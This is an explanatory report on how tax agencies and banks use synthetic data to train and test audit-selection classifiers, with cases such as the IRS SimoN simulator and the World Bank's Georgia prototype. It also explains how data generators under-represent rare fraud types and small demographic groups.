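# Synthetic training data and who gets flagged for audit

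## How automated audit selection works and what synthetic data are

Audit selection means choosing a few cases to investigate from a large number of tax returns, benefit claims or bank transactions. Many tax agencies, benefit offices and banks do part of this work with a statistical model that scores each case for its risk of fraud or error. Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program generates to replace or supplement real ones. An organisation may train or test an audit selection model on synthetic data and then apply it to real people.

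The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025. It closed 497,621 audits that year, according to *Compliance presence*, the enforcement section of its annual data book. That is fewer than two audits per thousand filings, though the figure is rough because the filings include forms of every kind. Software does a growing share of the sifting. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, 43 of them aimed at tax compliance and fraud (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the count had reached the hundreds by September 2026, and that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of these uses.

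### One return, from filing to outcome

Suppose a couple with two children file a return showing wages and a loss from a small roofing business. Employers and banks have sent the IRS forms reporting what they paid the couple, and a matching program compares these forms with the return. If the figures differ, the IRS contacts the couple to resolve the difference, usually without a full audit. It closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits.

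Next, the IRS checks returns against fixed rules. Its staff manual chapter on audits by mail, *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), describes the Dependent Database, which tests whether the children on a return meet the relationship and residency conditions for tax benefits such as the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low-income workers. A separate program flags the second and any later return that uses the same child's taxpayer number. For refundable credits, the IRS then uses risk scores to pick most of the returns it audits by mail. Software can open some of these cases and send the first letter, with little or no work by an examiner until the taxpayer replies.

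Returns that may need an examiner to meet the taxpayer follow a different path. The IRS gives every individual return a Discriminant Function (DIF) score, using confidential formulas built from the National Research Program (NRP), which audits a sample of returns to measure compliance. A higher score generally means a greater chance that an audit will find something. The method dates from 1969, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Only about 29 per cent of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023 began with a DIF score.

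To choose returns for audit by score, an agency sets a cut-off. The cut-off depends on audit capacity, the number of cases the agency can investigate. Planners multiply the number of examiners by the months they need to cover and by the average number of audits each examiner starts, then subtract the cases already in hand. The IRS's *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023) gives an example for one category of individual return, in which the agency needs 1,000 returns. Only 817 score 759 or more, but 1,644 score 735 or more, so the agency sets the cut-off at 735.

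If the roofing couple's return scores 740, it clears that cutoff and is flagged. If the agency had needed only 800 returns, the cutoff would have been 759 and the same return would not have been flagged. Whether a return is flagged therefore depends partly on the other returns' scores and on the agency's staffing.

The IRS started roughly 387,000 audits of individuals in fiscal 2024 and 307,000 in fiscal 2025, according to TIGTA counts reproduced by the tax-news site Taxgirl (2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

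The cases that a model puts forward make up the flag list. In the DIF system, an experienced examiner traditionally goes through them in descending order of score and decides whether to audit, which items to question and who should do the work. The IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026) bars that person from then auditing the same return, and managers review the decisions. (The IRS calls this step "classification" and the person a "classifier". From here on, a classifier is always a model.)

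Human review is a limited safeguard because reviewers can disagree. When the IRS gave the same returns to different employees, they reached different results, which was one reason the agency moved this step to software for individual returns. The software estimates an amount for each line of the return, treats large differences from the reported amounts as risky, and passes its top three issues to the examiner, who can ignore them or add others. GAO found that across the agency's compliance tools, the AI usually supplies a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to act on it.

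During the audit, the examiner either lists adjustments by issue and amount or closes the case without changing the tax. The share of audits that close without a change is called the no-change rate. The IRS treats a high rate as a sign of poor selection, because these audits take up staff time and burden compliant taxpayers. Staff revise the mail-audit rules each year based partly on past audit results, and TIGTA has pressed the agency to refine its newer models in the same way. Nobody learns what an audit would have found in the cases that close unexamined at the end of the plan period, or in the millions of returns below the selection cutoff.

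### What a classifier learns, and how to measure it

An audit classifier is a model that scores a case for its risk of fraud or error. Its developers start with past tax returns, each listing items such as income, deductions and dependants, and each labelled with an audit result such as "tax changed" or "no change". A training procedure then adjusts the weights given to items and combinations of items until returns labelled "tax changed" tend to score higher than those labelled "no change". This is supervised learning, and DIF is an early example. The newer IRS model that computes expected line amounts is unsupervised, which means it trains on returns without audit results. A supervised classifier learns whatever patterns link items to labels in its training records, whether or not those patterns hold among taxpayers.

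Confirmed fraud is rare in such files because most people do not commit it and proving it requires evidence of intent. The IRS completed 2,850 criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, but only 1,085 of them concerned tax crimes involving legal sources of income. The others dealt with matters such as money laundering and narcotics. An ordinary audit result shows that the tax was wrong, which may be due to fraud or an honest mistake on a form.

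The rarity of fraud makes a classifier's performance hard to describe. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 returns, 200 of them fraudulent, and can audit 300.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, here 120 out of 300, or 40 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the classifier flags, here 180 out of 9,800, or 1.8 per cent. Both figures reflect the same 180 wrongly flagged taxpayers, but the classifier looks much better by its false positive rate than by its precision. Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because a model that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent, while this classifier sorts 9,740 returns correctly and scores 97.4 per cent.

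AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the quality of the ranking rather than of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent return scores above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its weakness for audit work is that a model can raise its AUC by better ordering the returns below the cut-off, although the agency will audit none of them. The table contains 200 × 9,800, or 1.96 million, pairs of one fraudulent and one honest return. In 80 × 9,620 of these pairs, about 39 per cent, both returns lie below the cut-off.

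Sound measures of audit selection may conflict with each other. TIGTA found that in an IRS pilot of a new selection model for individual returns, audits produced more tax per examiner hour, but a larger share of them ended with no change to the return. The IRS had not decided to deploy the model.

### Synthetic data and their three uses

A generator is a program that makes synthetic records. Some generators learn from real records, and others simulate cases from rules and published statistics. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) concentrates on the learned kind and defines synthetic data as artificial data that mimic the distribution of the original. In the paper's notation, real records come from an unknown distribution P, which the generator estimates as P̂. Synthetic records come from a distribution Q, which should depend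 on the purpose of the data.

One purpose of synthetic data is to replace real records. The analyst receives only the synthetic file, so Q should be as close to P as privacy allows. Protecting privacy can move Q much further from P. Differential privacy, for example, is a formal guarantee that limits how far any one person's record can affect the output. To meet it, the makers add random noise, which moves Q away from the best available estimate of P. A classifier trained on such a file learns about taxpayers only from the generator's output, not from their real records.

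Synthetic data can also add rare cases to real data that the analyst still holds. Here the analyst deliberately makes Q differ from P. If Y = 1 marks fraud, the generator draws from P̂(· | Y = 1), its estimate of the distribution of fraudulent records. An agency with the 200 fraudulent returns in the table could add 9,600 synthetic ones and train on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. But unless the generator uses outside information, all 9,600 are derived from the original 200. If those 200 happen to include many roofers, the classifier may learn to treat roofing as suspicious, based on what looks like far more evidence than the agency has.

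Developers also use synthetic records to test software. They need returns in the right format, including unusual ones, to check that a system loads them, applies the rules and sends each case to the right queue. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the proportion of fraud is realistic. This testing does not distort which returns are flagged, as long as nobody uses the same records to estimate the classifier's error rates or set its cut-off.

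Synthetic data are attractive because tax and bank records are hard to share. US law forbids the IRS to disclose tax returns except where a statute permits it, and banks must keep their customers' information confidential. Outside developers still need data to work with. The IRS awarded two contracts worth $7.9 million in connection with its recent models for individual returns, and those models trained on real filings. A convincing synthetic file could go to a contractor, a university or another bank with fewer legal obstacles, though a generator that copies its source too closely can still reveal facts about real people.

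The other motive is a shortage of labels, which is getting worse at the IRS. Officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff will mean fewer audits and so less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones after a change in tax law. Synthetic cases could help fill this gap, but the generator that produces them is itself a model, and if it is wrong, generating more records will not correct the error. Abdel-Azim and colleagues warn that a generator built on mistaken assumptions can systematically misrepresent important features of the population.

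### Same totals, different people

The usual figures may not reveal such an error. For example, the 10,000 invented returns could consist of two subgroups of 5,000, each with 100 fraudulent returns, and the classifier might flag 60 fraudulent and 90 honest returns in each. Swapping the scores of 60 flagged honest returns in the first subgroup with those of 60 unflagged honest returns in the second would leave 90 flags in the first and 210 in the second. The selection rate ratio, one subgroup's chance of being flagged divided by the other's, would rise from 1 to 2.3, and an honest taxpayer in the second subgroup would be five times as likely to face an audit as one in the first.

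Every number in the table stays the same, as do precision, accuracy and the false positive rate. AUC also stays the same, because the trade doesn't change the set of honest scores or the set of fraudulent scores.

This arithmetic shows that the people a classifier flags can change while its overall accuracy and number of flags stay the same. It does not show whether training on synthetic data causes such changes in real classifiers. So far, no public evidence links synthetic data to disparities in deployed audit systems, including the well-documented racial disparity in audits of EITC claimants.

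## Where tax agencies and banks use synthetic data

The best-documented use of synthetic data in tax administration is an IRS program called Simulation of the Nation, or SimoN. It generates fictional households and businesses and prepares tax returns for them, and the IRS bought it to test software. The World Bank has trained a prototype audit classifier for the tax agency of the country of Georgia, using synthetic records. Many of the other claims about the use of synthetic data come from companies that sell it.

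### A simulated population for the IRS

In April 2020 the IRS asked companies how they would build a simulator like The Sims, a video game about running the lives of invented households. The agency wanted to give the simulator statistics on household incomes and family sizes and have it generate life events that change a person's taxes. IRS programmers have to test new and updated systems, and testing with real tax records is risky, Malone reported for the government-technology outlet MeriTalk.

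*Synthetic population for tax fraud detection testing*, a case study by Skymantics, the Florida company that builds SimoN, describes the made-up returns the testing unit already had. Staff produced them largely by hand, using random choices and fixed rules, and the returns left out many situations that occur among real taxpayers.

SimoN simulates its records from published statistics, so it doesn't need to be trained on tax returns. It first creates people, households and businesses with traits based on figures from sources such as the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Then it ages them year by year. People marry, divorce, change jobs, move house and die, and SimoN fills in the tax forms their circumstances require. The case study lists 65 traits, 30 kinds of life event and 70 automated tests that compare the output with the source statistics. The returns go into test runs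 of IRS systems such as the Individual Master File, the agency's main database of personal tax accounts.

This design protects privacy well. Skymantics stated in February 2025 that its staff had never seen or handled real taxpayers' data, so the simulated population contains no real tax return that anyone could recover.

By December 2025 the simulated population had grown to more than 13 million people, 6.4 million households and 360,000 businesses, according to Skymantics' white paper *Synthetic population data for automated testing and fraud detection* (2025). The company also claims that its data are "mathematically indistinguishable from production data", meaning real operational records, but it is hard to see how it could know this without having seen any. Its tests against public statistics can show whether the simulated country has the right number of married carpenters, but not whether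 those carpenters claim the same deductions as real ones. Checking that would require real tax records, which the IRS has. SimoN also checks every record against more than 14,000 business rules, but a return can pass all of them and still be one that no real person would file.

### Adding fraud to the simulation

A one-year contract worth up to $2.9 million, which began in June 2025, extended SimoN to cover taxpayers who break the rules. Skymantics announced the contract that August and said the data would help the IRS "train and validate fraud detection algorithms". But the government's description of the contract, reproduced on the procurement site HigherGov (2025), mentions only software testing. If the data is used only to test software, it does not change who gets flagged.

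Census tables do not record who cheats on their taxes, so the people who design SimoN's scenarios have to add the fraud themselves. The white paper calls this "intentional data poisoning." In one of its two examples, SimoN simulates a fraudster who uses an invented identity to file small, proper-looking returns for three years to build trust, then claims a huge refund in the fourth. Skymantics says such records let developers train fraud models on patterns that unfold over time.

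In the other example, a business with high receipts makes up expenses to wipe out its taxable profit. SimoN might give a small local service firm an advertising bill far larger than is normal for its industry. The stated purpose here is to check that the IRS's automated rules catch the mismatch.

The advertising record works well as a software test because the tester knows that a rule should fire and can check whether it does. But if a developer put the same record into a training file with the label "fraud", a roofing firm that advertised heavily in its first year would look like a known fraudster. Whether the classifier learned to flag such firms would depend partly on how many honest firms with large advertising bills SimoN had also created. Population and labour statistics give little help with that number, so someone has to choose it.

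Skymantics presents independence from past audits as an advantage, since historical records contain only the kinds of fraud that auditors have already found. This is a fair argument, because a new scheme has no past cases to learn from and simulating it may be the only way to prepare for it. The drawback is that whoever writes the scenarios decides what the classifier is trained to label as fraud.

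The current contract dates from June 2026 and runs for three years. It is worth up to $9.2 million and received five bids, according to HigherGov (2026), while its predecessor received one. Skymantics (2026) says it will simulate individuals and businesses in more complex situations, including under-reported income and identity theft. This time the company said the purpose was to test the IRS's fraud detection systems and did not mention training them.

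### Has SimoN trained a model that selects audits?

No public document shows that the IRS has trained a deployed audit classifier on SimoN data. The closest thing to evidence is an entry in the January 2026 AI inventory of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. According to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, the entry describes a deployed synthetic data engine that tests tax-processing systems and simulates fraud cases. FedScoop does not name the engine, but the description fits SimoN.

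"Deployed" here means only that the IRS is running the engine, whose records may not have been used to train a model that scores taxpayers. FedScoop found one other deployed IRS tool for fighting fraud, which weighs the output of several machine-learning models and flags suspicious cases for a person to review. The article does not cover the data used to train those models.

Where public documents describe the training data for IRS selection models, the data are real. The DIF formulas come from NRP audits. TIGTA found that the newer model, which picks out questionable lines on individual returns, uses all individual returns for a given tax year except those suspected of identity theft. The small-business division developed that model with the IRS's research office, while SimoN is a project of the testing unit, under the chief information officer. These facts don't rule out data sharing between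 the two projects, but they fit the government's description of SimoN as a testing tool.

The public record is also too incomplete for an omission to prove much. As of June 2025, the IRS had marked 65 of its 126 AI uses as sensitive, as research exempt from disclosure, or as both. It may mark a use as sensitive when the details would reveal how it enforces tax law, and a classifier that picks audits is an obvious candidate. GAO found that only 25 of the 61 uses the IRS could have disclosed appeared in the January 2026 inventory. Officials said that Treasury or the staff responsible for particular tools had withheld some of the rest. Even the internal list lacked several AI tools that, according to officials, the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases.

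### The World Bank's prototype for Georgia

The World Bank's Artificial Intelligence for the Selection of Audit Cases (AISAC) project comes closer to a real flag list, because it used synthetic records to train a classifier meant for choosing audits. The Bank's December 2025 brief, *Institutions in Action*, explains why a tax agency might want outside help. Besides the privacy concerns, there are no standard reference datasets, and agencies often start from scratch, without shared models or published reports of how well other agencies' models perform.

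The bank's GovTech Innovation Lab therefore built a generator to imitate the data that a tax agency handles. According to a World Bank blog post by Asami Okahashi and Charles Blanco, the team trained its algorithms on large sets of synthetic records, then fine-tuned the model on a smaller amount of high-quality, anonymised real data from the Georgia Revenue Service. It tested the model on a subset of the Georgian data.

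Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new cases, starting from the weights it has already learned. This appeals to a small tax agency because the model can learn general patterns from synthetic records and then be corrected with the agency's own cases. The size of the correction depends on how many real cases there are and how strongly the training procedure responds to them. For example, if the generator had exaggerated the link between construction work and evasion, a few hundred Georgian cases might not remove that link from the model. Okahashi and Blanco did not give the number of real cases or explain whether the generator had learned from real records.

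The researchers reported that their model identified potential tax evaders with 63 per cent accuracy, which they said was better than selection by fixed rules or by hand. This figure is almost impossible to interpret on its own, because a model that gives every case the same answer would be at least as accurate unless evaders made up between 37 and 63 per cent of the test cases.

The test may well have fallen within that range. Agencies tend to audit suspicious cases, so evaders could be common in a file of past audits. The authors may also have used "accuracy" loosely, to mean precision. In that case 63 per cent could be a good result, depending on how often Georgia's auditors found evasion by their usual methods. The post doesn't give that rate either.

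Even with a clearly good score, the team would not know whether the synthetic records had helped. To find out, they would need to train a second model on the Georgian data alone and test both models on the same cases. Okahashi and Blanco reported neither this comparison nor results for separate subgroups of taxpayers.

A later version of the World Bank post leaves out both the 63 per cent figure and the claim that AISAC beat older methods. The December 2025 brief mentions only a "promising accuracy rate" and still describes the tool as a prototype. AISAC is therefore evidence that a public body has trained an audit classifier on synthetic data, but it tells us very little about how well that works.

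### Invoices made from tax rules

GenRocket, a synthetic data vendor, says in a marketing case study (2024) that its records trained a system for detecting fraud in value added tax (VAT), a tax that businesses charge on sales at each step of a supply chain. An unnamed software company built the system to serve governments in more than 160 countries and had no real database to copy. Its programmers and financial experts studied the tax rules of one mid-sized country and wrote an 18-page specification. GenRocket used the specification to generate 1.4 million synthetic organisations and 990 million invoices in less than 30 days.

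VAT suits this method better than income tax does. A program can calculate the tax due on an invoice from the price, the rate and the exemption rules, so it can label miscalculated invoices with certainty. But a classifier trained on those labels learns to approximate the rules for calculating VAT. If a shopkeeper evades VAT by taking cash and writing no invoice, there is no miscalculation for the classifier to detect.

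Synthetic records can be biased, because whoever controls them also decides how often small firms cheat compared with large ones, and may get this wrong. GenRocket is therefore too optimistic in arguing that precise control over the records eliminates the bias that a copy of a real database would reproduce. The case study gives the mix of firm sizes, with "micro" organisations making up 83.87 per cent of the total, but not the rate of fraud within each size. It also does not give an error rate for the trained system or name any government that uses it.

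### Research in banking

Banks, like tax agencies, have difficulty with confidential records and scarce examples of fraud. *Downstream Task-Oriented Generative Model Selections on Synthetic Data Training for Fraud Detection* (2024), which carries a J.P. Morgan disclaimer, examines which generator a bank should use if it trains a fraud classifier on synthetic records. The paper evaluates generators with two aims, a classifier that performs well and one that people can interpret. It also calls for task-specific ways to audit generators and their output, since earlier work on such audits did not consider the field or the type of model.

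This research does not show that J.P. Morgan scores customers with a classifier trained on synthetic data. The Bank Account Fraud datasets, synthetic records derived from real applications to open accounts, are also a research resource.

Banks have an advantage over tax agencies in getting labels. A customer who finds a strange payment on a statement will often report it, and the bank then learns about a fraud that its classifier missed. Under-reported income has no such victim to report it, so a tax agency usually has to carry out an audit to find it.

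### Fewer audits to learn from

The IRS started about a fifth fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. Against this background, GAO's March 2026 report warned about a shortage of audit results for training models. IRS officials said that without good models the agency would be less able to collect revenue and to reduce the number of audits that end without a tax change. Its research office had also lost 63 employees who supported AI work, about a tenth of its staff. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might no longer have people to do the audits.

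The SimoN contracts do not show the IRS turning to synthetic data to make up the shortfall, though it would be reasonable to expect that. The new contract is worth about $3.1 million a year, slightly more than the $2.9 million for the year before.

SimoN is also a poor substitute for what the officials expect to lose. The agency learns something new about a real taxpayer from an audit, whereas the designers of a simulated fraud case choose its outcome. If Congress created a new tax credit, for example, Skymantics could add it to SimoN as soon as the rules were final, but would have to guess who would claim it wrongly.

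## How generators lose rare cases and small groups

In a simulation such as SimoN, the designers have to decide what fraud looks like. A generator trained on real records can reproduce the fraud that auditors have already found, but it is usually least accurate where there are fewest examples. Fraud is rare, and fraud within a small subgroup is rarer still, so the errors tend to fall on the records that are most important for training an audit classifier.

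### How each type of generator makes a record

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) is the usual baseline for adding rare cases. It picks a real fraudulent return x, finds the fraudulent returns most similar to it (five by default) and picks one of them, x′. It then places a new record at a random point on the straight line between the two, x + u(x′ − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. For any item, the new record's value can't be higher than both of the real values or lower than both.

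A synthetic record can also resemble honest returns. Suppose one fraudulent roofer reports receipts of $90,000 and expenses of $85,000, most of them invented. Another hides most of his income and reports receipts of $10,000 and expenses of $5,000. The record halfway between them has receipts of $50,000 and expenses of $45,000, which could easily belong to an honest roofer in a poor year, but SMOTE labels it as fraud. Such mixtures are uncommon when there are many fraud cases, because the nearest ones are usually alike. In a subgroup with only a handful of cases, even the nearest may be very different.

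A Gaussian copula models each column separately from the links between columns. The program converts each value to its rank within its column, then to the matching point on a bell curve, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. To make a record, it draws correlated bell-curve values and converts them back into dollars or categories. Each column comes out about right, but combinations of extreme values do not, because the bell-curve values become nearly independent far out in the tail. With a correlation of 0.5, a return in the top 1 per cent for deductions has about a 13 per cent chance of also being in the top 1 per cent for losses. For the top 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. If a real tax scheme produces huge deductions and huge losses together, the copula will generate too few cases of it.

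CTGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN) for tables. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into records, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell these records from real ones. Training improves both until the discriminator can do little better than guess. The main danger is mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few convincing kinds of record and omits the rest. To counter this, CTGAN picks a category during training, such as "farmer", and requires the generator to produce a record in that category. It picks rare categories more often than they appear in the data. This helps with individual rare categories but does little for rare combinations, such as a widowed farmer with foreign income.

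A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each record into a short code and then rebuilds the record from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray too far from a standard bell curve. To make a new record, the program draws a random code from that curve and decodes it. Because each code holds limited information, training favours differences that many records share, and the decoder tends to replace unusual details with averages.

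Diffusion models first add noise to real records in small steps. A record z₀ becomes √ā·z₀ + √(1 − ā)·ε, where ε is random noise and ā falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A neural network learns to reverse these steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new record. Abdel-Azim and colleagues report that diffusion models have outperformed earlier GANs and VAEs on common tests with tabular data. But the network's best guess at each step is an average of the real records that could have produced the noisy one, and common records dominate that average. With very little data, the network may memorise real records instead, which preserves the rare ones but exposes the people they describe.

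A language model can write a table row as text, one item at a time, starting with filing status, then number of children, then wages. Each item depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the row. Users often tune such models to favour likely continuations, which makes the rows more plausible but also makes rare values less common. The model may also fill gaps in the table with stereotypes from its general training about who commits fraud.

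Decision trees can build a row in the same order without using text. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) fits one tree for each column after the first. The tree sorts real records into groups, called leaves, by their values in the earlier columns, and the program counts how often each value of the new column occurs in each leaf. It then passes each unfinished synthetic record down the tree and draws its next value from the frequencies in the leaf it reaches. If the real file has only three widowed farmers with foreign income, the tree may put them in a leaf with other farmers, and their synthetic counterparts will then have other farmers' deductions.

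Rule-based simulators such as SimoN have different weaknesses, which come up later in this section.

### Cases missing from the sample

If 1 in 10,000 returns is of a certain type, a random sample of 10,000 returns will include none of that type about 37 per cent of the time, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. An agency would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A generator trained only on the sample has no information about a type that the sample missed.

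The rare type can also go missing when the generator produces the synthetic file. Suppose the generator reproduces the frequencies in its training sample perfectly and makes 10,000 records. The rare type will be absent from the file about 53 per cent of the time, because either the training sample or the generator's draw can miss it. Making a million synthetic records would almost remove the risk from the draw, but would not change the 37 per cent chance that the training sample missed the type.

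Even when rare cases get into the sample, their counts are unreliable. The typical chance error in a count is about its square root, so a count of 400 is usually off by about 20, or 5 per cent, and a count of 4 by about 2, or 50 per cent. If a subgroup makes up 2 per cent of an agency's 200 known frauds, the generator has to learn what fraud looks like in that subgroup from about four people.

When data on a subgroup are sparse, statisticians often borrow information from the wider population. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write a subgroup's pattern as θ₀ + δ, where θ₀ is what everyone shares and δ is how the subgroup differs. The less data a subgroup has, the more these methods pull its estimate towards θ₀. This reduces random error, but it can make the subgroup look more typical than it is. A generator with a single set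 of weights for the whole population does much the same, usually without anyone having decided how much to borrow.

### Training that rewards common cases

Most neural generators train by reducing an average error over all records, so a type of fraud that makes up one record in a thousand has roughly a thousandth of the influence on training. A standard measure of this error is log loss, which rises as the generator makes the real records less probable. If the generator produces the fraud at half its true frequency, the average log loss rises by about 0.0002. It rises by the same amount if half of all filers are married and the generator puts the share at 49 per cent.

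Log loss becomes infinite if the generator gives a real record zero probability, so models trained with log loss tend to give unusual records some probability, even if the amount is wrong. GAN training has no such penalty, so a GAN can omit a type of record altogether.

A generator can also be too simple to represent a small group whose pattern differs from the majority's. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this with artificial populations of two groups and a few yes-or-no traits. When they cut one group's share from half to a tenth, every generator they tried without strong privacy noise fitted that group worse. The simplest generators also fitted a group worse when its pattern was more complicated, even if the two groups were the same size. AIM, one of the more flexible generators, fitted the complicated pattern well unless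 the group was also small. The researchers suspect that AIM then selected a structure that suited the majority.

They found similar gaps in US census survey data on nearly 490,000 people, which included about ten times as many white people as black people. The table below gives the percentage of each group's records that would have to change for the synthetic data to match the real data, averaged over all pairs of columns. MST is a simple generator that links the columns in a tree. None of these versions adds privacy noise.

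| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Part of the gap is due to chance, because even a perfect generator would match a small group less closely than a large one. But a separate AIM model brought the figure for black men down to 3.0, so chance can explain at most about 3 of the 12 points in the shared model, and most of the error came from fitting one model to everyone.

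### Blurring the line between odd and fraudulent

Spreading probability around the real records causes a problem too, because it fills in gaps that exist for a reason. Some honest returns look strange. A roofer who buys a truck in a slow year may report a large loss, and a fraudster may report the same loss without having bought a truck. The two returns might differ only in whether the depreciation claimed fits the date and price of a purchase. If the generator blurs that detail, its honest and fraudulent roofers will look alike.

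Even slight blurring of the boundary between honest and fraudulent returns matters when honest returns are much more common. In a file with 9,800 honest returns and 200 fraudulent ones, moving 2 per cent of the honest returns across the boundary puts 196 of them among the frauds.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, worked out how random noise affects a rare region that borders a common one. Records are densest at the core of the rare region, so noise moves more of them out of the core than into it. At the edge, the neighbouring majority is so large that more records may drift in than out. The rare region can therefore gain records while its most typical cases disappear. A fraud count could likewise look healthy even though many of the records counted were honest returns that noise had shifted.

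### Privacy noise and small groups

Differential privacy uses a number ε, the privacy budget, to limit one person's influence. No single record may change the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε, so a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

A common way to meet this requirement is to count the people in each cell of a table and add random noise from a Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity (the most that one person can change a count) divided by ε. If both are 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is 28 per cent of the count in a cell with 5 people but 0.03 per cent in a cell with 5,000.

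A generator usually needs many tables, which all share one budget. If it splits a budget of 1 equally among 20 tables, the standard deviation in each cell rises to 28. That is more than five times the true count in the cell of 5, but less than 1 per cent of the count in the cell of 5,000.

The effect on small groups depends on how the generator handles the noise. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared three private generators on data that included census and hospital records. PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to a set of small tables and changes any negative count to zero, so noise can raise an empty cell but never lower it. As a result, small groups came out larger than they really were (the "Robin Hood" effect). PATE-GAN, a private version of a GAN, made small groups smaller (the "Matthew" effect). When women made up less than a tenth of the census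 file, it produced hardly any women at most privacy settings. DP-WGAN gave mixed results.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic files generally lost more accuracy on the smaller group, or lost it less predictably, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk that group, so correct group sizes would not have solved the problem. At very strong privacy settings, PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and the outcome, even though the researchers had balanced the data so that none existed. In tax audit data, a false link like this would make one sex look more prone to fraud.

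Some of the loss occurred without privacy noise. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights in a test with handwritten digits to about a tenth of the usual level, PATE-GAN produced no eights, even with the privacy protection switched off.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) cites later studies of generators that, like PrivBayes, work from small tables. These methods usually preserved accuracy for subgroups better than private GANs did, and sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups. The choice of generator may therefore matter as much as the privacy budget. But Andrey and colleagues found that large gaps can remain in table-based generators even without any noise, so an agency can't assume that a looser budget will close those gaps.

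### Training on the output of earlier generators

All these losses can build up if each new generator learns from the output of the last, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage in which the tails disappear and a late stage in which most of the variety has gone. The early stage can begin even with a generator that copies frequencies perfectly. With samples of 10,000, the type of return with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is missing 53 per cent of the time after one round and 76 per cent after five. Once it is gone, it can't come back without new real data.

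The size of each synthetic file affects how fast the errors grow. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give a formula for the simplest case, estimating an average from data with a variance of 1. If the real sample has n records and the later synthetic files have n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected squared error is 1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …, one term for each file. Ten files of equal size, counting the real sample, give ten times the error of the real sample alone. If each file is twice as large as the one before, the total never exceeds 2/n. Larger synthetic files can therefore limit the added error, but they cannot reduce the original 1/n.

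Keeping real data in the training set helps more. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round of training a language model, its performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and added each new batch to it. Their language models did not get worse over successive rounds, while models trained only on the latest synthetic batch did. Keeping all the data worked less well for a series of VAEs trained on photographs of faces. The later faces still varied in major traits such as sex, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

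Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact condition for recovery when the data follow a bell curve in any number of dimensions and nobody can tell real records from synthetic ones. The real records added in each round make up some share of all the data so far. If the sum of these shares grows without limit, the estimates eventually converge on the truth, and otherwise they do not. Any fixed percentage of real data in each new batch is enough, however small. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half, it improves more slowly and can take extremely long to converge.

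*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training file grows. Both this and the earlier, more hopeful result can hold, because a model that stops improving does not necessarily get worse from one round to the next.

For audit selection, the more important limit of the reassuring theorem is that it covers only averages, variances and correlations. A file can get these nearly right and still lack a rare kind of fraud. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each round of training combined fresh real pictures of clothing and accessories with synthetic ones, some with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a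 similar problem in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened while the usual measure of how well the models predicted text was still improving.

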